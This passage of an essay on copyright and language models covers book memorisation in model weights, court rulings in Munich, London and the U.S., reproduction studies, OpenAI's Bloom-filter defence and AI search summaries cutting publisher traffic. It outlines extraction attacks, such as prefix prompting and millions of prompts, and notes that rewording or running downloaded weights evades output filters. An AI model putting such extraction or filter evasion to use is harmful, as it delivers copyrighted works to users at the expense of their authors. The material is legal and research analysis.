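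Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of attempts. They use 100,000 attempts as an example. A court could reasonably choose a much smaller number.

### Are the weights a copy?

If weights can contain a copy of a novel in the legal sense, a developer may infringe its copyright just by making or sharing the model, even if no user sees a line of it. U.S. judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically a derivative work, such as an adaptation, of everything in its training data. They have not decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on that question in November 2025.

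In the Munich case, GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the court as finding that "both the memorisation in the language models" and the chatbot's reproduction of the lyrics infringed copyright. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, very simple prompts, such as asking for a song's refrain, were enough to produce the lyrics. The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

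The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that corresponded to the lyrics. In a translation in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the judges call the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and leave open how memorisation works in detail. Mondaq reports that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100 percent. At 99.9 percent per token, a 50-token passage would appear in about 95 percent of attempts, so the songs were probably closer to *Harry Potter* than to *The Da Vinci Code* in how reliably they could be extracted. Lemley and Cooper say the decision is under appeal.

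In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim about training after admitting that it had no evidence the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Getty also claimed that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that this claim depended on whether making the weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

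According to the law firm CMS, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" under the relevant law. But she held, in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of patterns and features learned during training. In December 2025 Getty won permission to appeal, arguing that an infringing copy need not itself contain a copy.

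Smith's description fits most training images, since each has only a small effect on the weights, but not all. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so for those images the weights evidently hold more than general patterns. Showing that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs would need separate evidence about those photographs. Lemley and Cooper also note that the two cases involved different models, media and evidence, so both courts could have been right about the works they considered.

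### Toothpicks, brain scans and ingredients

Legal scholars also disagree about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. OpenAI said that *The New York Times* had manipulated ChatGPT into reproducing its articles. The economist Tyler Cowen supported OpenAI by joking that the *Times* should sue the toothpick company, because you could find today's lead article by measuring a toothpick precisely enough and converting the number into text. On this view, the copying happens only when someone writes the right prompt.

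Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a short prompt brings back hundreds of words of an article, the words must come from the model, not the prompt. They conclude that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in copyright law's sense. They call regurgitation, in which a model reproduces memorised text whatever the user intended, a symptom of memorisation, not its cause. The toothpick comparison fails because the person measuring the toothpick supplies all the information. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about Microsoft Word, which could be said to "contain" *Hamlet* only in the sense that a user can type the play into it.

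Comparing prompt length with output length works well for a 304-page novel but is unreliable for short texts. Using specially chosen prompts that were shorter than their targets, Cooper and colleagues got an old Llama model to produce both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. According to Lemley and Cooper, they compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may hold information about what a person saw, but a recognisable image appears only after another system has inferred it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no second system, since the model that holds the information also generates the text. This is a good answer for text that comes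 out at the first attempt, but it is less convincing when a researcher has to run a thousand attempts and compare each one with the book, because the researcher then also contributes to the result.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a middle position, finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. A work that comes out only once in thousands of varying attempts would probably not count as a copy. They compare what the model holds in that case to a set of ingredients rather than a finished product. They reason that if the one output in a thousand that matches the book were stored in the model, the other 999 would have to be stored there too.

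They also give the counterargument that the memorised version isn't just one possibility among many, because it may have a probability of one in a thousand while each alternative has a probability of one in a hundred million. A search for the most probable continuation may find it on the first try, so the number of attempts needed depends on the method as well as the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run such a search but a chatbot user can't, and it would be odd if the same weights contained a copy for one person and not for the other.

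This position is narrower than the one Cooper took with Grimmelmann, that any model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these lawsuits, though he was not working for any clients in July 2026.

Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, and Cooper and colleagues calculate that if people have downloaded them a million times, Meta could face claims over a million distributions of *Harry Potter*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers would make far fewer copies, even if the model had memorised as much. U.S. courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order infringing copies destroyed. Developers can't easily avoid these penalties by deleting one book from a model, because removing information from trained weights is very difficult and may be impossible.

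A copy in the weights could still be lawful. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy as too trivial to count if nobody can practically extract it, although they admit this would extend existing law. The copy might also be fair use if it only helps the model write new text. That argument is harder for a developer that publishes its weights, because it distributes the model rather than only using it internally.

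### Threshold, work and effort

The recovery test needs one threshold for whether a model has memorised a work and another for whether people could use the model in place of the work. A passage that the model generates with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ may be good evidence of memorisation, but no reader will ever get it by repeated prompting. Hayes and colleagues set no general limit because what counts as a reasonable risk depends on the information. Leaking a credit card number once can do real damage, but a model can replace a novel only if it gives the reader hundreds of pages in the right order.

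Copyright law treats each work separately, so it makes sense for the test to do so too. A company can truthfully say that its model reproduces less than 1 percent of its training data, and the copyright holder of *1984* could still have an excellent case. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor way to bring claims about memorisation, because the amount memorised varies from book to book, sometimes even between books by the same author. Their results also count against the claim that models contain every work they trained on.

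Effort is harder to define. A 300-word page contains about eight 37-word passages, so if each has a probability of 0.1 percent, recovering the page takes about 8,000 attempts on average. Reconstructing a page from HathiTrust's index might take more, about 60,000 searches, but the searches would confirm each correct word, whereas nothing in a model's output shows which of the thousand answers for each passage is correct. For a weakly memorised book, the recovery test should probably give the same result as it did for the library, but Llama 3.1 70B produced the whole of *Harry Potter* in a single run.

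The number of attempts also matters less when many people use the same model. If a million users each entered the opening of a passage, and the model had a 0.1 percent chance of continuing with the original text, about 1,000 of them would see it. This assumes that ordinary users type such openings and that the company's filters don't stop the output. Cooper and colleagues think responsibility should depend partly on how hard the text is to extract. The case against the developer is stronger if simple prompts produce the text, and weaker if a user, perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, ran thousands of prompts to get it.

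A high score doesn't prove that anyone lost a sale. Cooper and colleagues doubt that many people would use a model to pirate a novel when there are easier ways. But they still see a difference from the Google case, where the judges were satisfied that the stored scans were secure. Someone who downloads a model's weights can keep trying to extract books from them, and no company can stop them.

Google could guarantee that part of every book in Google Books stayed out of reach because it permanently withheld about a fifth of the text. A model developer can't offer such a guarantee. When Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context from *Beloved*, they measured coverage of about 12.5 percent, but with 800 tokens it was nearly 80 percent. A developer who has to prove fair use can report that a particular method recovered very little of a book, but a better method may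 recover much more.

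## What ordinary users receive from a model's memory

Researchers deliberately extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1, but most people ask chatbots for things like a cover letter or an explanation. A judge who cares about what reaches the public therefore needs evidence about ordinary use, which researchers have studied much less than extraction. The available studies suggest that chatbots often repeat short strings of existing text but seldom long ones, and that they can retell a novel's plot without repeating any of its sentences.

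### Copying that nobody asked for

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 3,696 harmless requests, such as writing a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial. The companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. They measured each answer's overlap rate, which is the share of its text that falls inside strings of at least 50 characters (about nine words) also found in the web text, ignoring anything the request supplied. For example, a 1,200-character answer containing one 60-character match has an overlap rate of 5 percent.

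The average rate ranged from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini to more than 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations between users and older models.

The human comparison texts were stories, explanations and film reviews posted online after the models' training ended. The median human text had no overlap. Human film reviews averaged above 7 percent overlap, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews that matched older text almost completely, 122 were copies of earlier reviews.

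A 50-character match can be a cliché, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which Llama repeated. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5 percent of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and a smaller Claude model reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server.

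The models' explanatory writing overlapped with the web collection three to ten times as much as their creative writing did. Much of what ordinary users received was therefore factual or functional text, which copyright protects less strongly than fiction. Overlap was also nearly twice as high for news events from before the models' training ended as for later ones, so phrases common to all journalists can't account for the whole effect. The true rates are probably higher, because the collection lacked recent pages and private sources.

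A 2026 study could check matches against the training data itself. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, used three models whose developers publish everything they trained on. They compared the usual extraction attack, with its 50-token prompts, against ordinary sentences that do not occur in the data. They then counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text:

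| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

To compare ordinary use with attack, they calculated a propensity score,

P = f_ordinary / (f_ordinary + f_attack),

where each f is a rate of copying. If 1 percent of ordinary outputs and 9 percent of attacked ones contain copied text, P is 0.1. A score of 0.5 means that the attack made no difference. For near-verbatim copying, ordinary sentences scored between 0.02 and 0.20.

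The last row of the table shows that a model can copy more with no prompt than under attack, but the unprompted outputs were mostly software licences, code and templates, and few people send a chatbot an empty message. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, and that training could raise or lower the rates. Their prompts also left out requests that name a book or an author without quoting any text, which are common.

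### What the court records show

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria found that Llama reproduced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract training text. A study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, but the two findings may not conflict. The study supplied the words before each 37-word passage, so a model could score highly without ever reciting a full page.

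In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but noted that Anthropic had put software between the models and their users to block infringing text. He likened this to Google's limits on snippets. His reasoning makes a developer's filter legally relevant, because the same model without it might have supported a different case.

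In the OpenAI litigation, the company turned over a much larger body of evidence, 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against the authors suing it, reports that its expert searched them for text from 212 books and found 14 instances of verbatim or near-verbatim copying, or 0.00007 percent of conversations. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. The brief also states that none exceeded 0.017 percent of a book, which is hard to believe of the 122-word passage because the book would have to be about 700,000 words long.

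OpenAI's separate *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) in the news publishers' cases reports 24 verbatim instances in the same 20 million conversations. The publishers' own experts found no higher rate, and the longest passages the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words.

Both groups of plaintiffs also tried to force the models to reproduce text. The authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which consisted of a passage from a book and an instruction to continue it. The longest continuous passage he got was 1,899 words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the novel. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that OpenAI does not offer to the public, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles in dispute.

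Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says the models reproduce the authors' material to users, while OpenAI's brief says the authors have admitted that ChatGPT does not provide even excerpts of their books. The public versions of both briefs redact much of the evidence.

The news publishers also dispute the sample itself. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, substituting millions of the logs they had requested, and redacting the rest too heavily. In July 2026, they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. The sample also has undisputed gaps. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), it covers conversations from December 2022 to November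 2024 and excludes business customers and people who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it also leaves out temporary and deleted chats.

A second set of logs helps to show whether the low rate merely reflects OpenAI's filter. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before it installed the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors' side later reported 31 instances in 108 million conversations. If that total combines these 88 million logs with the earlier 20 million, as the sum suggests, copying was already very rare before the filter existed.

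These percentages are shares of all conversations in the sample, most of which had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' works. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned one of the 212 books, the sample would contain 2,000 such conversations, and 14 copies among them would be a rate of 0.7 percent. That is still low, but it is ten thousand times the published figure and closer to what an author would want to know.

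### When a summary copies a novel

Searching a model's output for words that match a novel won't detect a summary, but copyright covers more than a novel's exact wording. Courts have long held that a plagiarist can't escape liability by rewording, and a detailed plot and its characters can also be protected expression. Judge Stein applied that principle to ChatGPT in October 2025.

Judge Stein denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. His main example was a ChatGPT summary of *A Game of Thrones*. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), he wrote that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it took the setting, plot and characters. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes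 him as saying that the summary conveyed the feel of the book by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He thought a jury could reach the same conclusion about ChatGPT's outlines for sequels.

Stein had earlier ruled the other way on news. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) recounts OpenAI's argument that the book summaries were like the news summaries he had found not substantially similar to the original articles. But a summary of the bridge article repeats facts, while a summary of Martin's novel repeats events that Martin invented.

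The ruling let the claim continue without deciding whether any summary infringed or whether fair use would excuse one that did. Stein noted that most of the other outputs were far less detailed. OpenAI now argues that its summaries resemble those anyone can read for free online and have not harmed book sales.

### Measuring plots and characters

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this kind of copying automatically in *CopyBench*. To test literal copying, they gave models 200 words from a popular novel and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 almost exactly. To test non-literal copying, they took human-written plot summaries of 118 novels from the study-guide publisher CliffsNotes and had GPT-4 list 20 significant events from each. They then gave a model the opening of a story based on one event, asked for an original story, and used software to count how many of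 the novel's other events and characters appeared. A story counted as copying events or characters if the overlap passed a threshold of five events or three character names.

| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained as an assistant | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, blocked from repeating protected word sequences | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
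| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The smallest Llama model almost never reproduced a novel's text verbatim but sometimes reused its characters. OpenAI's newer model reproduced less text verbatim than its predecessor but reused more plot and characters, so a developer who tracked only verbatim copying would have recorded the change as progress.

These rates do not describe ordinary use, because each prompt began with a scene from a famous novel. People who checked a sample agreed with only about two-thirds of the events that the counting software flagged. An overlap of five events also doesn't show that a story infringes, since two stories about a school for wizards may share a sorting ceremony, a rival and a forbidden room.

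Later work has not solved that problem. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark, found that its automatic similarity score could not distinguish a harmless summary from a detailed paraphrase of the plot, the distinction that matters in Stein's courtroom. Two language-processing specialists and a law student had to read the outputs instead. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) points out that overlapping events are usually not a concern in news, because they are facts. So a score for non-literal copying is meaningful only if the program that produces it takes into account whether the work is fiction.

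A good summary is also only weak evidence that the developer copied the book, because a model can learn a plot from reviews, study guides or fan sites. *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to summarise fifty books from memory. When asked for Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle*, DeepSeek-R1 described the television series. The author might still have a claim over the output even if the model learned the plot from other sources.

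### How developers keep memorised text from users

OpenAI describes four defences. The first is removing duplicates from the training data, because a model is more likely to memorise repeated text. The company first removed exact copies, then near-copies, and later looked for passages quoted on many pages, such as lines that reviewers often repeat. This reduces memorisation but does not end it. Barmina and colleagues found that two of their models, when given no prompt, still reproduced long passages that occurred only once in the training data in more than 4 percent of outputs.

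Training choices are the second defence. OpenAI trains the model on the whole dataset before repeating any excerpt, and it uses techniques that discourage the weights from fitting one example too closely. These methods can't single out copyrighted text. As OpenAI says, a model has no way to distinguish a common idiom from a famous line in a novel during training, because both are sequences that appear often.

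After that, OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The Llama results in *CopyBench* suggest how much assistant training can reduce copying. It cut near-exact copying from 10.5 to 0.2 percent, but it also lowered the model's score on questions about the books' contents from 40 to 30, so users lost some of the facts along with the text. In another model, Mixtral, assistant training reduced recitation but increased the copying of events from 1.3 to 2.0 percent.

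The last defence is a filter that checks text as the model produces it. Comparing every answer with trillions of words would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way of checking whether a piece of text is on a list. It starts as a long row of zeros. For each listed passage, several functions turn the words into positions in the row, and the filter changes those positions to 1. To check a new passage, it computes the positions again. If any of them still holds a 0, the passage is certainly not on the list. If they all hold 1, it probably is. With m positions, n passages and k functions, the chance of a false alarm is about

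(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Ten positions per passage and seven functions give a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent.

Such a filter never misses an exact copy of a passage on its list, but OpenAI's list covers only a subset of the training text, chosen by testing which passages the models were prone to repeat. Small changes in wording also defeat the basic design. If the list held the sentence "The bridge had been humming for weeks before anyone measured it", an answer that changed "had been humming" to "hummed" would not match and would get through. Longer lists with shorter passages catch more copies, but they also block more sentences that were not copied.

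Filters of this kind do not detect copied plots. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter version, which stops the model from choosing any word that would complete a protected sequence. As the table shows, near-exact copying fell to 0.6 percent, but the copying of events and characters hardly changed. Instructing a model not to copy is less effective. In the tests by Aerni and colleagues, this cut the overlap rate of Llama models from about 16 to 6 percent, but models still occasionally repeated strings of 600 to 700 characters.

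A filter also applies only to people who use the developer's own service. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave it out, so the reasoning in *Bartz* helps Anthropic more than it would help a company that publishes its model weights.

### Rare copies at large scale

If courts judge training by realistic outputs, as Sag proposes, OpenAI's log figures are the best evidence so far in a developer's favor. OpenAI also says that the Google Books ruling required a meaningful effect on the market. It notes that Google's opponents had recovered up to 16 percent of a book, while the news publishers' experts recovered an average of less than 4.4 percent of each article they could partly extract.

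The 4.4 percent is an average, so the model could have reproduced an article almost in full, which weakens the comparison with Google.

Even rare copies add up across many users. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, every billion conversations would deliver about 700 fragments from the authors' 212 books and 1,200 from the publishers' articles. A user who believes a fragment is original may republish it.

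Both arguments can be right, because they concern different acts. The rate is some evidence of why OpenAI copied the books for training. A company that wanted to distribute novels would not build a product that quotes 32 words of a novel in about one of every million conversations. The count measures how many individual answers might infringe, and a fair use ruling on training would not excuse those answers. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that any particular output similar to an article would need its own analysis.

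When a model outputs short fragments of long books, the number of people who receive them adds little to a claim of substitution. Two sentences don't replace a novel, even if 700 people each see two. The claim is stronger for short works, because thirty-two words can be a whole poem or the chorus of a song. A court should therefore compare the length of the copied text with the length of the work and consider what people asked for.

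Realistic outputs are the right evidence of the purpose of training only if they cover everything users receive. The log searches covered matching words but not detailed plot summaries, which people plausibly request and which Stein thought a jury could find infringing. OpenAI's low figures therefore do not weaken the part of the authors' claim that concerns those summaries.

The expression test works best on single answers. It catches a recited article or lyric, and after Stein's ruling it should also catch a retelling that copies a novelist's invented plot in detail, while still allowing a chatbot to report the facts in a news story. Software can detect recitation fairly well, but detailed retellings still need human readers. The test is less reliable for judging a whole product, because Google's snippets were fair use despite failing a strict version of it, and Ross lost on fair use even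 though it passed.

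## Answers written from retrieved web pages

OpenAI's logs cover what its models repeat from memory. A chatbot that searches the web doesn't need to have memorised an article, because the system copies the text into the model's input when someone asks a question. The answer may follow the article's wording or give its facts in new words, and either way the reader may never visit the newspaper's site. Visits are easy to count, so researchers can apply the demand test more directly to this use than to any other.

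### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the humming bridge is still open. A language model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search index, which records the words on each web page a crawler has saved, returns a ranked list of addresses that includes the regional newspaper's article. Software then downloads the page, or opens the crawler's saved copy, and strips out the menus and advertisements.

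Many systems use only part of each page. They cut the text into passages and score each one against the question. One common method converts the question and the passage into two lists of numbers, q and p, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The score is

s(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|),

which is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If the software cuts the 1,200-token article into four equal passages and keeps the best two, half the article goes into the model's input word for word. Passages from other sites go in too, along with the question and an instruction to answer from these sources and cite them.

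The model then writes the answer token by token. The probability of each token now depends on the retrieved passages as well as the weights, so the word "humming" becomes far more likely. Finally, the system adds links to the pages it used.

The recovery test is of little use for a chatbot that answers from retrieved web pages. Such a chatbot could reproduce almost any page it fetches, because repeating text already in its input is easy. How much of that text users receive depends on the instructions and filters the developer adds.

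An ordinary search engine uses the same index but stops once it has the list of addresses. It shows a headline, a line or two of text and a link, so anyone who wants more has to visit the newspaper's site. Whether a written answer replaces that visit depends on the question. One sentence is enough for someone who only wants to know if the bridge is open on Monday, but someone who wants to know how engineers traced the hum will probably still open the article.

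### Fewer clicks under Google's summaries

The most widely seen answers of this kind are Google's AI Overviews, summaries that usually appear above the links on its results page. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center published an analysis of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. According to Particle News' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*, people clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent of searches without a summary and 8 percent of searches with one, and they clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of searches that had one.

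Pew observed people's searches, but Google decided which ones got a summary. A question such as "how long to boil an egg" may be more likely to trigger a summary and less likely to lead to a click even without one. Some of the gap between the 8 and 15 percent click rates could therefore come from the kinds of questions rather than from the summaries. Google called Pew's method unrepresentative and said it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day.

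A randomised experiment avoids the problem of differing questions. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports one with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks early in the year, participants installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to a group. One group saw Google as usual. For a second, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap, which participants generally didn't notice. A third had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

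Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary clicked 0.38 unpaid results on average, while people whose summary was hidden clicked 0.61, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reports that a revised version of the paper puts the fall at 39.8 percent. When Google offered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

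About 42 of every hundred searches show a summary, and each summary reduces clicks to websites by 0.23, so websites lose about ten visits per hundred searches. Google says that summaries lead people to search more, which could make up for some of this, but Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches or in clicks on advertisements. People who never saw a summary were as satisfied with their searches as those who did. This weakens the argument that the public gets a better service in exchange for publishers' losses, though two weeks is a short time to notice a benefit.

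The experiment can't separate the effect of a summary answering the question from the effect of it pushing links down the page, which might reduce clicks somewhat even if the same space held a picture. The effect was concentrated in searches where the summary came first on the page. The study leaves out phones and counts visits, not income. The AI Mode group clicked through far less often, but many of its members dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who stayed may have liked AI answers more.

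### Wikipedia and ChatGPT

Wikipedia publishes its page views, so researchers can look for losses over a longer period. According to Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), which cites a *New York Times* report, human page views of the English edition fell by 8 percent in a year. That figure alone doesn't identify the cause, since readers may have moved to chatbots or video, or may have left without switching to anything else.

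Yoganarasimhan and Khosravi compared English articles with the same articles in languages for which Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews. They estimated that the summaries cut daily traffic to the English articles by about 15 percent. This is a natural experiment, because Google's rollout separated the two groups rather than the researchers. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else may have reduced English traffic at the same time. ChatGPT could have done so if English speakers took it up faster.

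OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) presents contrary evidence on ChatGPT itself. It reports that Avi Goldfarb, an economist the company hired, used data on individuals to test whether taking up ChatGPT changed how often they visited the news publishers' websites, and found no effect. The brief adds that the publishers' experts criticised his analysis but offered no measurements of their own, and that *The New York Times* has gained subscribers since ChatGPT appeared.

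Both findings could be correct. An AI Overview appears where readers choose a link, while most people open ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the news. Goldfarb studied adoption of the whole product, so other uses, such as writing letters and doing homework, could hide an effect of its web search. The comparison also assumes that people who adopt ChatGPT would otherwise have kept reading the news much as non-adopters did. Subscriber numbers are weak evidence of whether readers are leaving, because a newspaper can gain subscribers through games and recipes while losing casual readers.

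### When Google News left Spain

Newspapers made similar complaints about Google News, which shows headlines and short extracts from many publishers. In 2014 Spain passed a law requiring such services to pay for extracts, whether or not a publisher wanted the money. Google closed its Spanish news site that December. If the site had been taking readers from newspapers, their traffic should have risen after it closed.

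Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found the opposite in a 2020 study. They compared Spanish news sites with unaffected sites before and after the closure, and estimated that daily visits to the Spanish sites fell by 8 to 14 percent, with smaller sites losing more. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál (2021) tracked individual readers and compared Google News users with similar people who hadn't used it. After the closure, the former Google News users viewed about 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Large publishers kept roughly the same total traffic, so the loss fell mainly on small ones.

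Google News and AI Overviews both copy from news sites and link back to them, but visits to publishers fell when Google News was withdrawn and rose when AI Overviews were hidden. Readers have to click on a headline to learn the rest of the story, whereas a summary often includes it. The Spanish studies don't show how long an extract can be before it works like a summary, because Google withdrew the whole service and didn't test extracts of different lengths.

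Calzada and Gil also studied Germany, where Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that had not agreed to free use. Visits to sites owned by Axel Springer, which had refused, fell by 8 percent. The publisher lost readers by refusing on its own, even though the newspapers as a group might have had good reason to refuse.

### Whose lost visits count

Agarwal and Sen came close to observing a diversion ratio directly, because they removed the new product. Their result is about 0.23 visits per summary, in total across all the sites in the search results.

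That number overstates the loss that copyright law recognises, because it includes readers who wanted only a fact. To correct it, researchers would have to separate summaries that only report facts from those that reuse an article's expression and measure the lost clicks for each group, which these studies did not do.

The figure is also a combined loss across sites, while copyright claims concern individual works. Suppose 1,000 people search for news of the bridge, five newspapers have each published an article on it, and a summary reduces their visits by 230 in total, or 46 each. If one newspaper blocks the crawler, Google can write much the same summary from the other four articles. The newspaper still loses its 46 visits, and its link disappears from the summary. Measured one article at a time, the copying therefore appears to cause no loss, although copying all five articles causes the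 loss of 230 visits.

American courts have a partial answer, because the fourth fair use factor covers the effect of widespread copying, which lets them count the joint loss. The correction for facts remains, and it is largest for routine news, which several newspapers are likely to cover. It is smaller for an exclusive investigation, because no other site could supply the summary.

### Fetching and training in the OpenAI case

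In a brief proposed to Judge Stein on 29 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, argues that training OpenAI's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). It also argues that merely copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" at all, which would make the case depend entirely on what happens afterwards. Stein approved 56 outside briefs on 6 November, and Wikimedia's was among the few that supported neither side (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

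Wikimedia's interest comes from its licence. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text free of charge if they credit it and release adaptations under the same terms. But those terms bind only people who need permission, so if retrieval is fair use, a chatbot can repeat a Wikipedia article without crediting anyone. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* reports that Wikimedia also has data agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. A ruling that retrieval needs permission could make such agreements more valuable.

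OpenAI argues that its web search tool, Browse, does what the law allows any reader to do. It says the tool can consult fifty sources on hurricanes and return the main facts in new words, with links, and that publishers can't stop it from telling users who the New York Philharmonic's new music director is. OpenAI also argues that publishers gave implied permission for Browse to use their articles. This argument has precedents in search engine cases where site owners knew how to keep their pages out and didn't.

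Wikimedia has to be careful with the first point, because Wikipedia's editors also read newspapers, restate the facts and cite the source. If that is lawful for them, it is hard to see why it would be unlawful for a chatbot. Wikimedia's argument is stronger when a chatbot reproduces passages than when it only reports the information in them. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, Wikimedia also worries that unlimited fair use could leave the web with fewer sources for editors to cite.

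The US government supported OpenAI on training, but its position is compatible with Wikimedia's distinction. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government asked courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs and to look for a distinct use that substitutes for protected expression. A chatbot answer that closely follows a fetched article could be such a use.

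### Cohere and Perplexity

In February 2025 a group of publishers including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian* sued Cohere, whose Command models can search the web, in the United States. They complained about full copies of their articles and about what they called substitutive summaries. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim over summaries, arguing that they only reported facts. She refused in November 2025 because she thought a jury could find that some of them went beyond the facts and followed the articles' wording and structure too closely.

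This ruling is compatible with Stein's ruling for OpenAI on news summaries, since both judges looked at how much of the original writing remained in the summary. Neither judge decided whether fair use would excuse a summary that does copy expression.

Perplexity sells a search engine that answers in prose and is built almost entirely on retrieval. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued the company in October 2024 and quoted its invitation to users to "skip the links". The phrase resembles Meltwater's sales pitch and is useful evidence of purpose, because it suggests that Perplexity expected its answers to replace visits. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to another court. Her ruling addressed where Perplexity could be sued, not copying. *The New York Times* filed its own suit that December.

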